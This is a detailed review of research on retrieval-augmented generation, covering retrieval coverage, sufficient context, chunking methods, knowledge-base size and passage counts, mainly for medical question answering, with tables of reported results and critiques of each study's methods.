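Suppose that advice on antiplatelet drugs for a patient with claudication needs three facts from the Cochrane review: the lower risk of death from any cause, the lower risk of cardiovascular death and the doubled risk of indigestion. If, for each fact, the three probabilities are 90%, 80% and 90%, each fact reaches the answer 65% of the time. If the facts are lost independently of one another, all three reach it only 27% of the time.

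If a single abstract contains all three facts, the retriever finds or misses them together. The average completeness is still 65%, but the chance of a complete answer rises to 52% (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9³). Complete answers are therefore more likely when one document, such as a systematic review, contains all the facts. Real answers can be more complete than calculated here, because the model may supply a missing fact from its training.

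### Sufficient context

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat coverage as a yes-or-no property. A question has sufficient context if the information in the passages makes some answer plausible. The model may combine facts from different passages, but the connections between those facts must also be in the passages. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to determine which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

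The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so the doctored Cochrane abstract, with its risk ratio of 1.24, would count as sufficient context. This is useful because a system can check for sufficient context without knowing the correct answer. But passages that contradict each other count as insufficient, and a strict reading of this rule would exclude many medical questions on which published trials disagree.

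To apply the definition to large question sets, Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, as the judge. They prompted it to list the steps needed to reach an answer, check each step against the passages and then give a verdict. Its verdicts matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. Checking only whether the passages contained the reference answer word for word matched the labels on 81%.

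The judge found sufficient context for 77% of the questions in FreshQA, which come with hand-picked web pages. The share was only 45% for Musique, whose questions require two to four linked facts, although its makers supply 20 passages per question and describe the questions as answerable.

The table shows, in percent, how five models from 2024 responded to the 115 cases with human labels. Of these cases, 63 had sufficient context and 52 did not, so one answer changes a percentage by about two points.

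| Model | Sufficient: correct | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

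Even with sufficient context, four of the five models gave a wrong answer at least 12% of the time, so better retrieval alone would not remove all errors. With insufficient context, every model abstained more often than it answered wrongly. This doesn't fit well with Joren and colleagues' conclusion that models without sufficient context tend to answer wrongly more often than they abstain. They base that conclusion mainly on the larger question sets, especially those with questions that require linking facts.

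On those larger sets, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered between 33% and 61% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some of these were yes-or-no questions that a model could guess. For others, the passages supplied one missing fact and the model filled in the rest from its training. Without any passages, GPT-4o also correctly answered 48% of the HotpotQA questions, many of which draw on two Wikipedia articles.

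Adding passages made the models abstain less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without passages and on 18.6% with them, while GPT-4o's abstention rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate reportedly fell from 84.1% to 52%, but its accuracy on the three large sets means it could have abstained on at most about half the questions.

Fewer abstentions are an improvement only if correct answers replace them. Joren and colleagues found that passages raised the small model Mistral-7B's correct answers on Musique from 6.6% to 28.8% and cut its abstentions from 29.8% to 11.8%, but its wrong answers fell only from 63.6% to 59.4%. On HotpotQA, its wrong answers fell further, from 60.4% to 44.2%.

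Models sometimes answer correctly even when the judge finds the context insufficient, so a system that always abstained in such cases would lose those correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the judge's verdict with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and made the system abstain when the combined score was low. Among the questions the system answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2 to 10%, compared with using confidence alone. Training Mistral-7B on examples with the answer "I don't know" worked badly. On Musique, the model abstained less than before, and its wrong answers rose to about 75%.

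### Where the facts got lost in 200 medical questions

Sufficient context is judged once for the whole prompt, whereas Kim and colleagues followed individual facts from retrieval to the final answer. Half of their 200 questions came from patients on an online consultation site, and half were practice questions for the American medical licensing examination. The reference answers contained 1,925 essential statements, nearly ten per question. Doctors marked these statements for the patients' questions, and GPT-4o extracted them from expert explanations for the examination questions.

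The 18 medical experts made 80,502 judgments. The largest share, 30,800, were about whether each of the 16 retrieved passages supported each essential statement. In another 26,032, the experts matched the references in the models' answers to the passages. The rest were about whether the models' statements were true and whether the answers contained the essential statements.

The knowledge base combined the four sources in MedCorp with 723,000 passages from clinical guidelines, and the retriever was MedCPT. The experts counted a passage as relevant if it supported at least one essential statement, even partially.

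| | Patients' questions | Examination questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that were relevant | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Essential statements covered | 40% | 26% | 33% |

The models received about 3.5 relevant passages and 12.5 irrelevant ones per question, and two-thirds of the essential statements were missing from the prompt. Retrieval was worse for examination questions, probably because their long case histories contain many details that the retriever tries to match. The experts' judgments don't show whether the missing statements were absent from the knowledge base or were there but not retrieved, because nobody checked the knowledge base for them.

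Retrieval clearly caused some failures. When the question was whether poison ivy is contagious between people, the retriever returned text about a comic-book villain and a 1992 film, both named Poison Ivy. Llama-3.1-8B then described the fictional character.

Judging by their citations, the models also used the relevant passages poorly. Of the passages GPT-4o cited, 41% were relevant (precision), and it cited 49% of the relevant passages (recall). Llama-3.1-8B had a precision of 43% and a recall of 28%.

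GPT-4o and Llama also added references that weren't among the passages. These made up 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's. The researchers searched for them online and couldn't confirm 13% of GPT-4o's additions and 77% of Llama's, many of which had invented titles or authors.

### Effects on factuality and completeness

With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were free of factual errors fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. GPT-4o's drop is a net change of 12 answers out of 200, which could be chance. For example, if 36 answers had got worse and 24 had got better, a gap this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Measured by individual statements, factuality fell by 1.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama. The evidence that retrieval failed to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

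The truth of a statement varied with the kind of source that the model cited for it:

| Source cited for the statement | GPT-4o: true | Llama-3.1-8B: true |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant passage | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| An irrelevant passage | 95.2% | 85.5% |
| A reference of the model's own | 96.4% | 85.0% |

Llama's statements were wrong more than twice as often when it cited an irrelevant passage as when it cited a relevant one. For GPT-4o, the differences were small. These are only associations, as with the citations in the neurology study, but some errors can be traced to particular passages. One patient asked for the safest amount of Advil (ibuprofen) to take at one time. GPT-4o answered 400 mg, apparently because several retrieved studies had used 400 mg as their standard dose for other purposes.

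For completeness, Kim and colleagues compared the same essential statements with and without retrieval. The table shows how many of them the answers included.

| Passage supporting the statement | GPT-4o without | GPT-4o with | Llama without | Llama with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 68.2% | 71.7% | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 65.3% | 60.6% | 57.2% | 56.0% |
| Not retrieved | 64.2% | 62.1% | 51.3% | 44.8% |

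Cited passages look better than uncited ones partly because of how the groups were formed. A model that includes a statement is more likely to cite the passage that supports it. The last row doesn't have this problem, because the retriever had finished before the model began to write. On essential statements that no passage supported, Llama's completeness was 6.5 points lower than when it answered without any passages, because it left out statements that it had included without them.

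Poor coverage therefore deprives a model of new facts and can also lead it to omit facts it could have stated without the passages, presumably because it uses them as a guide to what the answer should contain. Two-thirds of the essential statements had no supporting passage, and the loss on these outweighed the gain on the rest. Overall, the share of essential statements in the answers fell by 5.4 points for Llama and 0.4 for GPT-4o.

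### Filtering the passages and rewriting the question

The first of two remedies Kim and colleagues tried was to remove irrelevant passages before they reached the model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B as a filter on 3,200 of the experts' relevance judgments. The filter raised the share of relevant passages in the prompt to 59%, but it kept only 66% of the relevant passages. GPT-4o without this training was stricter and kept only 32% of them.

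The second remedy addresses coverage directly by having the model answer the question with its reasoning, then searching with that answer instead of the question. A short text that names the likely diagnosis is easier for a retriever to match than a long case history. In a test on MedQA, the share of retrieved passages that the filter classified as relevant rose from 13% to 32%. Both searches used the same knowledge base, so much of the missing material was already there, but the original query had not retrieved it.

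The rewritten query contains the model's first guess, so if that guess is wrong, the search may return passages about the wrong disease.

The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with 16 passages on five sets of multiple-choice questions, in percent.

| Question set | No passages | Plain retrieval | Filtering | Rewriting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 76.2 |
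| MMLU (medical) | 73.8 | 76.4 | 75.8 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (medical) | 62.0 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| MedMCQA | 52.8 | 57.8 | 63.6 | 60.4 | 62.2 |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6 | 16.2 | 18.4 | 17.6 | 20.6 |

With both remedies, accuracy is higher than without passages on every set, but by less than a point on MMLU-Pro. Kim and colleagues report larger gains on some sets, up to 12 points on MedMCQA, because they take the best of six settings for the number of passages. Choosing the best setting also improves plain retrieval. With 32 passages, it reached 62.0% on MedMCQA, compared with 64.8% with both remedies. On MMLU-Pro it reached 64.2%, higher than any result with both remedies.

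For GPT-4o, the two remedies together raised accuracy by 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA. They did not improve accuracy on MedQA, MMLU or MMLU-Pro, where the model already scored 92.2%, 93.0% and 86.4% without passages. Neither BM25 nor a newer encoder was consistently better than MedCPT as the retriever across the five sets.

### Whether a larger knowledge base helps

One way to supply missing facts is to add documents to the knowledge base. In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) built a knowledge base of 1.4 trillion tokens from general web pages and specialist sources. On questions that depend heavily on knowledge, a small model with retrieval could outperform a larger one without it. This suggests that a larger knowledge base can be an alternative to a larger model.

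Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Less LLM, More Documents*, measured the effect of collection size more directly. They divided 264 million English web pages at random into twelve parts and searched one part, then two, up to all twelve. The model always received eight passages. The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-8B's answers that exactly matched a reference answer on three sets of general questions.

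| Web pages searched | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 30.2 | 62.9 | 21.7 |
| 44 million | 33.4 | 68.8 | 22.0 |
| 110 million | 35.4 | 71.0 | 23.4 |
| 264 million | 35.8 | 73.3 | 22.9 |

Most of the gain from enlarging the knowledge base comes from the first few additions. Doubling it was enough for the 4-billion-parameter model to overtake the 8-billion one on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Beyond about five times the original size, Ning and colleagues could no longer tell whether each added part helped. Small gains can still add up, though, and the smallest model's score on Natural Questions rose from 22.8% to 25.1% between five and twelve parts.

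To find the cause, they counted how often at least one of the eight passages contained the reference answer. This share grew with the knowledge base. They then divided the share of questions that retrieval newly solved by this coverage, as a measure of how well the models used what they received:

$$\text{utilisation}=\frac{P(\text{correct with passages}\mid\text{wrong without})}{P(\text{a passage contains the answer})}$$

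The ratio stayed almost constant as the knowledge base grew, at no more than about 42% for any model. So the larger knowledge base helped by supplying more answers, and the models became no better at using them. The 42% probably understates how well the models used the passages, because the numerator covers only questions that the model got wrong by itself, while the denominator covers all questions, including easy ones whose answers are on many web pages.

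Wang and colleagues, by contrast, saw accuracy fall as they added documents to their fictional company's files. The two results are compatible because those files held every needed document from the start, so the added documents could only compete with the needed ones in the search. Each added part of the open web also brings new pages with answers. Of the three probabilities, growth raises the chance that a fact is in the knowledge base and lowers the chance that the retriever finds it. Whether accuracy rises depends on which change is larger.

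In *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Stenzel and colleagues (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model passages from either 1,000 or 10,000 important Wikipedia articles. The size of the collection seems to have made no difference. The model's ROUGE-L score on TruthfulQA was 23.9 with the small collection and 23.8 with the large one, and on MMLU it was 8.9 with both. The researchers conclude that quality and relevance matter more than size.

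But this experiment had little chance of detecting an effect. The model received only two passages of 64 tokens each, and ROUGE-L is a weak measure of truth. Adding retrieval from the small set also barely changed the share of true statements (from 52.8% to 53.9% on TruthfulQA, and from 64.6% to 63.7% on MMLU). Li and colleagues do not report these factuality scores for the larger set.

Choosing additions carefully can keep a knowledge base useful without letting it grow indefinitely. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) filtered a web crawl from 894 billion words down to 172 billion, then added textbooks, research papers, mathematics, forums and other sources to reach a total of 380 billion. Giving Llama-3.1-8B ten passages from this collection raised its accuracy on the academic questions of MMLU-Pro from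 39.8% to 53.1%, and its average over all their tests from 48.3% to 55.1%.

They stress that no single source is enough, but their results support this less clearly when the search method and number of passages are held constant. With three passages and the simpler of their two search methods, the full collection averaged 52.2%, compared with 51.6% for mathematical texts alone and 51.3% for educational texts alone. On competition mathematics, mathematical texts alone scored 52.7% and the full collection 50.3%. Much of the remaining gain came from more accurate ranking and more passages, which help a system use the coverage it already has.

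### Searching more than once

A single search often finds some of the needed passages but not all of them. In the smallest version of the company's files, with 1,144 documents, BM25 returned at least one needed passage for 94.7% of the answerable questions but every needed passage for only 56.4%. A system that searches repeatedly could use the first results to look for what is missing.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 150 of their questions with Qwen3.6-27B. In one version, the model received the five best passages from a single BM25 search. In another, it began with the same five passages but could then search again in different words or read more of a document. In a third, it had no ranked search and had to list folders, look for exact strings and open files, as a programming assistant does. The scores combine correctness with completeness.

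| Method | 1,144 documents | 511,959 documents | Needed documents found (large set) | Tokens per question (large set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One BM25 search | 81.3 | 54.8 | 65.6% | 5,800 |
| Repeated BM25 search | 90.1 | 69.4 | 72.4% | 101,000 |
| Browsing files | 87.1 | 36.9 | 36.8% | 895,000 |

On a collection of half a million documents, repeated search scored 14.6 points higher than a single search (95% interval 9.2 to 20.1) and used about 17 times as many tokens. The share of needed documents it found rose by only 6.8 points, so better document coverage probably explains only part of the improvement. The model could also read further in documents the first search had found, which may have supplied facts missing from the five passages.

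Repeated search improved coverage but still missed more than a quarter of the needed documents, and for 22% of the questions it found none of them. It also lost 21 points as the knowledge base grew. Browsing lost 50 points, because a model that opens one folder at a time covers a smaller share of a larger collection. More effort therefore helped mainly when each new search could rank the whole knowledge base.

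The benefit of browsing also depends on the question. With 42,587 documents, browsing scored 56 on questions that ask for a complete list or account, compared with 27 for a single BM25 search. But on questions the documents could not answer, a model that kept browsing sometimes gave an unsupported answer, while a model with one set of passages usually declined to answer.

Repeated retrieval can make answers worse if new passages replace the old ones. Li and colleagues had their system search again while the model was writing and swap the passages each time. The ROUGE-L score on TruthfulQA was 23.9 without new searches, 23.3 with a swap every five tokens, and 20.3 with a swap after every token. Each swap can remove a fact needed for the rest of the answer. In the company test, earlier results stayed available to the model, which is probably one reason searching again helped there.

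Repeated search is not always necessary. Lyu and colleagues report that one search of their collection matched or outperformed a system that searches the web repeatedly. They tested this with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. A passage that explains the right method may be enough for such questions, but a question about a company's projects may need facts from several specific files.

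### Documents chosen to fit the questions

The surest way to get good coverage is to choose the documents after seeing the questions. Moëll, Farestam and Beskow (2025) did this openly in a small experiment in *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*. One part of their benchmark has 535 multiple-choice questions from the clinical examination for doctors in Sweden. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 52.15% of them correctly without passages and 65.57% with medical documents that the researchers had selected, a gain of 13.42 points.

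They warn against reading much into this gain, because they built the benchmark and so knew what kinds of question it contained and could supply text tailored to them. In their view, the experiment shows only that one can add context that answers specific questions, not that retrieval improves medical understanding or makes a model safe for clinical use. In their conclusion, however, they present the same gain as a promising route to clinical reliability.

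The size of the gain is also uncertain. The test with documents covered only 488 questions, while 52.15% corresponds to 279 correct answers out of 535, so the two figures seem to come from different sets of questions. Depending on how the model did without documents on the 47 questions left out, the gain on the other 488 could be from 8 to 18 points.

Some of Gemini's gain with passages may have come from a change in how it formatted its answers, rather than from medical knowledge. The benchmark counts an answer as wrong if it departs from the required format, for example by omitting the letter of the option. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 scored above 84% on the same examination without passages, so Gemini's 52% may include many answers that were marked wrong only for their format.

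Other experiments have a milder version of the same problem. The neurologists, for example, restricted retrieval to the two websites from which their questions came. Such tests provide a useful upper limit by estimating what a model can do when coverage is nearly complete. For an ordinary system, experts could check whether the knowledge base contains the facts needed to answer a sample of questions, which would distinguish missing documents from failed searches.

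## How long the passages are and how many the model sees

A retriever ranks pieces of documents, and the model sees only the few highest-ranked pieces. Granularity, the size of these pieces, involves three choices: the unit the retriever searches, the unit the model reads, and the total amount of text in the prompt. The first two can differ, since a system can search single sentences and then show the model the paragraphs around them.

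Many experiments change at least two of these at once: passage length, the number of passages (*k*), and the total amount of text. If researchers double the passage length and keep *k* at five, the total amount of text also doubles, and either change could explain a difference in accuracy.

### Two ways to spend 4,000 tokens

A prompt with room for 4,000 tokens of retrieved text, or about 3,000 English words, could hold 8 passages of 500 tokens or 40 passages of 100 tokens. A 500-token passage is about as long as a detailed research abstract, and a 100-token passage is three or four sentences long.

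Short passages allow a more precise match to the question. An encoder gives each passage a single vector, so the vector of a long passage on mortality, bleeding and indigestion blends the three subjects. The vector of a short passage on mortality alone is closer to that of a question about mortality. Forty short passages can also come from more documents than eight long ones, which helps when the needed facts are scattered. But the fortieth passage usually fits the question less well than the eighth, and several of the 40 may repeat the same fact.

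Long passages keep qualifications next to the statements they limit. A 500-token passage from the Cochrane review would probably include the risk ratio, the patient group and the comparison with placebo, but also a lot of text irrelevant to the question. If the model sees only eight passages, each bad match also takes up an eighth of the retrieved text.

A system can combine the two by searching the 100-token pieces and showing the model the 500 tokens around each of the best eight. The model then sees both the precise match and the qualifications around it, but still from at most eight places.

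### Ways of cutting documents

| Method | What the retriever searches | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | Pieces of equal length, often overlapping | The same pieces |
| Sentence window | Sentences or other short pieces | The match and the text around it |
| Auto-merging | Small pieces that belong to larger blocks | The whole block, if enough of its pieces match |
| Topic | Stretches of text on one subject | The same stretches |
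| Whole document | Abstracts, articles or web pages | The same documents |
| Single facts | Short statements that make sense alone | The statements, or the passage they came from |

The simplest method cuts text into passages of a fixed length, regardless of content. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) describes two common refinements. One repeats 64 tokens between neighbouring 256-token passages, so that a statement near a cut is more likely to appear whole. The other searches 128-token pieces and returns the 256-token passage around each match.

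Auto-merging extends this idea to several levels. Agosti, D'Errico and colleagues tested one set-up in *Evaluating RAG approaches for Question Answering* where blocks of 2,048 tokens contain blocks of 512, which contain pieces of 128. If a search finds enough pieces of one block, the system replaces them with the whole block.

A program can split documents by topic, either at their headings or where the meaning changes from one sentence to the next. Leaving documents whole suits abstracts but not long pages.

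In *Dense X Retrieval* (2024), Chen and colleagues argued that single facts are a better unit to search than passages. In their method, a program rewrites each text as self-contained statements. For example, "They lower mortality" might become "Antiplatelet drugs lower mortality in people with claudication". The method has a risk in medicine because an exception can become a separate statement that the retriever doesn't return.

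### How a cut can make a true document misleading

Suppose a guideline reads: "Offer clopidogrel to patients with claudication. Do not offer it to patients with active bleeding." A doctor asks whether a patient with claudication and a bleeding ulcer should take clopidogrel. If the two sentences are in different passages and the retriever returns only the first, the model may well answer yes. That advice would be dangerous even though it is faithful to the passage, which quotes the guideline word for word.

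Returning both pieces might not help, because the second names neither the drug nor the disease. A model that reads that piece among passages on other drugs can't tell what "it" refers to. Keeping the two sentences together or repeating the drug's name in each piece solves the problem.

In *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models*, Gomez-Cabello, Prabha and colleagues (2025) found such failures in textbook chapters on rhinoplasty, or nose surgery. Surgeons often write an instruction, its timing and its exceptions as one unit. Cutting the text into fixed lengths removed the timing and safety conditions, and grouping sentences by topic separated the exceptions from the rule.

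### Cutting methods and the accuracy of medical answers

Gomez-Cabello and colleagues also measured the effect on answers. They split the same chapters into passages in four ways and had Gemini 1.0 Pro answer 30 common questions about recovery from the operation, with the five best passages in the prompt. Two doctors rated the answers.

| Cutting method | Fully accurate | At least partly accurate | Share of relevant passages found |
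|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length, up to 1,000 characters | 13% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Sentences grouped into six topics | 30% | 73% | 0.75 |
| Single facts, regrouped into passages | 33% | 73% | 0.71 |
| Adaptive length, up to 500 words | 50% | 87% | 0.88 |

The adaptive method started a new passage when the next sentence differed too much in meaning from the previous ones. Only its advantage over fixed-length cutting was statistically significant. The choice of where to cut may not explain the whole rise from 13% to 50%. A passage of 500 words is about three times as long as one of 1,000 characters, so the model may have seen far more text. The adaptive passages also had short headings that another model wrote, which could have helped the retriever.

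The other two rows are even harder to interpret. Grouping by topic produced only six passages, and the system retrieved five of them for every question, so the model received most of the source text or as much of it as the prompt could hold. The researchers also regrouped the single facts into passages of up to 500 words, so they didn't test searching for individual facts, as Chen and colleagues had proposed.

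Other medical studies suggest the same, but in less detail. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) cut textbooks into passages that stayed within one section and ended at the end of a sentence. In preliminary tests, fixed-length passages cut without these rules had given about the same results as no retrieval. *Breaking It Down* (2025) reports better answers from Llama-3.1-8B with passages of varying length than with fixed-size ones, but it scored the answers by their similarity to reference answers, using ROUGE among other measures. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions*, the retriever found the evidence for all ten questions when a textbook was cut by topic, and for eight when it was cut into fixed lengths. A difference of two questions could easily be chance,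 and finding the evidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

### Passage size when the amount of text stays the same

Li and colleagues varied passage size from 48 to 192 tokens and always gave their model two passages. ROUGE-L stayed between 23.9 and 24.5 on TruthfulQA and between 8.9 and 9.0 on MMLU. Going from 64 to 192 tokens lowered the share of true statements by about a point on TruthfulQA and hardly changed it on MMLU. This is weak evidence about passage length in general, because even the largest setting gave the model only 384 tokens of retrieved text.

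Li and colleagues also tried Focus Mode, which searches for single sentences. With 120 sentences from 120 documents, 65.9% of the statements on MMLU were true, about two percentage points more than with two ordinary passages. They credit the gain to concise, precise context. But the 120 sentences total perhaps 3,000 tokens, while the two passages had 128, so the gain could equally come from showing the model more text.

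Bennani and Moslonka (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, avoided this problem by filling the prompt to a fixed length. They cut Wikipedia into passages of 50 to 500 tokens and added the best ones until the prompt reached the limit. The model, Ministral-8B from 2024, had to answer general questions from the passages or write "NONE".

The model wrote "NONE" more often with larger passages, presumably because fewer fit in the prompt, so it covered fewer places in the documents. Bennani and Moslonka recommend passages of 150 to 300 tokens. Splitting documents at the ends of sentences worked better than splitting them at a fixed number of tokens, and merging sentences on the same topic didn't improve results further with budgets up to about 5,000 tokens.

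Overlapping the passages by 20% increased their number by a quarter without improving the answers. This may not hold for medical guidelines, because the questions had short answers, such as a name or date, which rarely depend on an exception in the next sentence.

Agosti and colleagues compared 3 passages of 1,024 tokens, 5 of 512 and 9 of 256, so the total length was similar but not equal. GPT-4o-mini answered questions about four technical documents, and a language model judged the results. On 60 factual questions, the faithfulness score rose from 0.94 with the longest passages to 1.00 with the shortest, while the relevance score for the retrieved text fell from 0.51 to 0.32. The shorter passages therefore brought in more unneeded text. The study didn't measure whether the answers were true.

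Relying on very few places in the documents was riskier. Agosti and colleagues searched for sentences, then added back the text around each match. The score on the factual question fell from 0.83 with three matches to 0.65 with one match and a wider window of surrounding text. Both versions scored 1.00 on conceptual questions.

### Many short documents or a few long ones

In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) changed the number of documents without changing the total length. They used 2,417 questions from Musique, each with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs, most of them distractors. They removed distractors step by step and lengthened the remaining paragraphs with text from the same Wikipedia pages. The facts needed to answer each question stayed in the prompt at about the same position.

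Models usually answered better with fewer documents. Scores rose by 5 to 10% for the large Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 models, while Qwen2 did about equally well with any number. However, Levy and colleagues kept every needed paragraph when they reduced the number of documents, and in a real search, cutting the number of passages can remove a needed one. The result therefore may not show that the 8 long passages are a better choice than the 40 short ones.

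The number of documents may also matter less than their content. When Levy and colleagues used random Wikipedia paragraphs instead of distractors, the large models did better when given more documents. Lengthening a paragraph also replaces a distractor with text that may be less misleading.

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, tested this explanation by keeping the number and length of the passages fixed and replacing the strongest distractors with real passages that resembled the answer less. The share of exactly correct answers rose by 6 points for Phi-2 and 4.5 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, both very small models. Prompt length therefore can't explain all the harm that competing passages do.

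### The form in which the model reads the content

A system can also rewrite or shorten documents after the search. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 forms of the same Wikipedia pages on 2,391 questions with short answers. The retriever searched paragraphs, but the model read the five pages they came from, each cut off at 10,750 tokens. If none of the five contained the answer, the researchers replaced the last one with a page that did.

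For each form, they checked how often the answer remained in the page known to contain it. The table shows seven of the forms and, for comparison, two other conditions. The last two columns give the share of answers that a judging model accepted.

| What the model read | Length | Answer survives | Qwen3.5-9B | Mistral Nemo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pages | 100% | 98.6% | 81.3% | 73.9% |
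| Pages as lists of single facts | 119% | 98.8% | 81.1% | 73.6% |
| Text with about half the words removed | 47% | 98.5% | 79.0% | 76.5% |
| Summaries of each section | 44% | 97.8% | 78.8% | 77.9% |
| Half the text, without its most predictable parts | 51% | 81.9% | 69.8% | 71.0% |
| Short summaries written for the question | 2% | 95.2% | 80.8% | 75.5% |
| 100-word extracts that BM25 chose | 4% | 52.8% | 60.7% | 60.3% |
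| Only the page with the answer | | | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| No pages | | | 40.0% | 47.5% |

Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy depended mostly on whether the text it was given still contained the answer. Removing half the words left the text barely coherent but lowered accuracy by only two points, while an equally short version that lost the answer more often lowered it by over eleven. No altered version gave Qwen, Gemma or Llama significantly higher accuracy than the original pages. Ross and colleagues suggest that gains reported for particular ways of rewriting documents may partly reflect how often the rewritten text keeps the answer.

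Chen and colleagues proposed single facts as the unit to search, but Ross and colleagues changed only the unit shown to the model, so their result for single facts doesn't settle whether Chen and colleagues were right. Ross and colleagues' measure would also miss the clopidogrel error, because it checks whether a short answer is still in the text, and "offer clopidogrel" would still be there if the exception were dropped.

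The short summaries are only 2% of the original length, but a 70-billion-parameter model had to read each whole page along with the question to write them. Writing the summaries took close to a minute per question. When a one-billion-parameter model wrote them instead, Qwen's accuracy fell to 51%.

### How accuracy changes with the number of passages

In *On the Influence of Context Size and Model Choice in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Vladika and Matthes (2025) gave models increasing numbers of passages for 1,130 BioASQ questions that require a written answer. They used either oracle passages, which experts had chosen, or passages that BM25 retrieved from about ten million PubMed abstracts. The score is the average probability, in percent, that an answer implies the experts' reference answer, as estimated by a second model.

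| Passages | GPT-4o, oracle | Mixtral 8x7B, oracle | GPT-4o, BM25 | Mixtral 8x7B, BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.9 | 29.4 | 23.9 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 29.3 | 36.5 | 18.9 | 23.5 |
| 5 | 31.5 | 48.7 | 20.9 | 26.1 |
| 10 | 32.5 | 50.7 | 21.5 | 28.9 |
| 15 | | | 26.5 | 31.1 |
| 20 | | | 27.9 | 32.0 |
| 30 | | | 27.4 | 31.6 |

Even one oracle passage helps, and the next few help Mixtral far more than GPT-4o. Going from five to ten adds little, partly because only about a third of the questions had ten oracle passages. With BM25, both models do worse than without retrieval until the prompt has more than ten passages. Both were instructed to answer from the passages, so a poor set could keep them from using what they learned in training.

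Vladika and Matthes conclude that answers improve up to about 15 passages, but the sudden jump between 10 and 15 is odd. GPT-4o gains 2.6 points between 1 and 10 passages, then 5 points between 10 and 15. With vector retrieval, it gains 1 point and then 7 over the same ranges. The researchers added the larger passage counts only for this part of the study, and some unreported difference between the runs could have contributed to the jump.

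Vladika and Matthes also used very short passages. In the part of the study with a small knowledge base, they took only the best-matching sentence from each abstract. If they did the same here, 20 passages would total perhaps 600 tokens, less than two whole abstracts. A recommended value of *k* is therefore hard to apply without knowing the passage length.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested 1, 3, 5, 10, 25 and 50 whole PubMed abstracts, which BM25 had retrieved. On written answers, ROUGE-L changed by less than 0.2 points between 5 and 50. On multiple-choice questions, the best number depended on the model:

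- **Mistral-7B** declined steadily after 3 abstracts and reached 51.2% at 25 and above.
- **Llama-3.1-8B** peaked at 5, with 72.8%.
- **Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B** did best with 25 or more.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues recommend five abstracts as a default. This is a compromise, since one of these models does best with fewer and two others do best with many more. They give a single figure for Mistral-7B at both 25 and 50 abstracts, which could mean that the prompt had hit a length limit and the model never received the extra abstracts.

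Technical questions show a similar pattern. Mereu, Carcangiu and colleagues (2026), in *Specializing LLMs to Low-Documented Domains with RAG*, asked five models 101 questions about a software toolkit for virtual reality. A judging model's scores generally rose as the first few documents were added, for example from no documents to four, and then levelled off at a number of documents that differed between models. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found only small differences with the more recent Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of exactly matching answers stayed between 41% and 46% for 1 to 20 documents and was highest at 5 and 10.

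### Why the best number differs

In the formula used earlier for whitelisting, a larger *k* raises *c*, the share of questions whose answer is in the prompt, but can lower *a*, the accuracy on those questions. Suppose *c* is 70%, *a* is 90% and accuracy on the remaining questions is 50%. Overall accuracy is then 78%. If five more passages raise *c* to 75% and lower *a* by one point, overall accuracy rises to 79.3%. If the model is more sensitive to the extra text and *a* drops by three points, overall accuracy falls to 77.8%.

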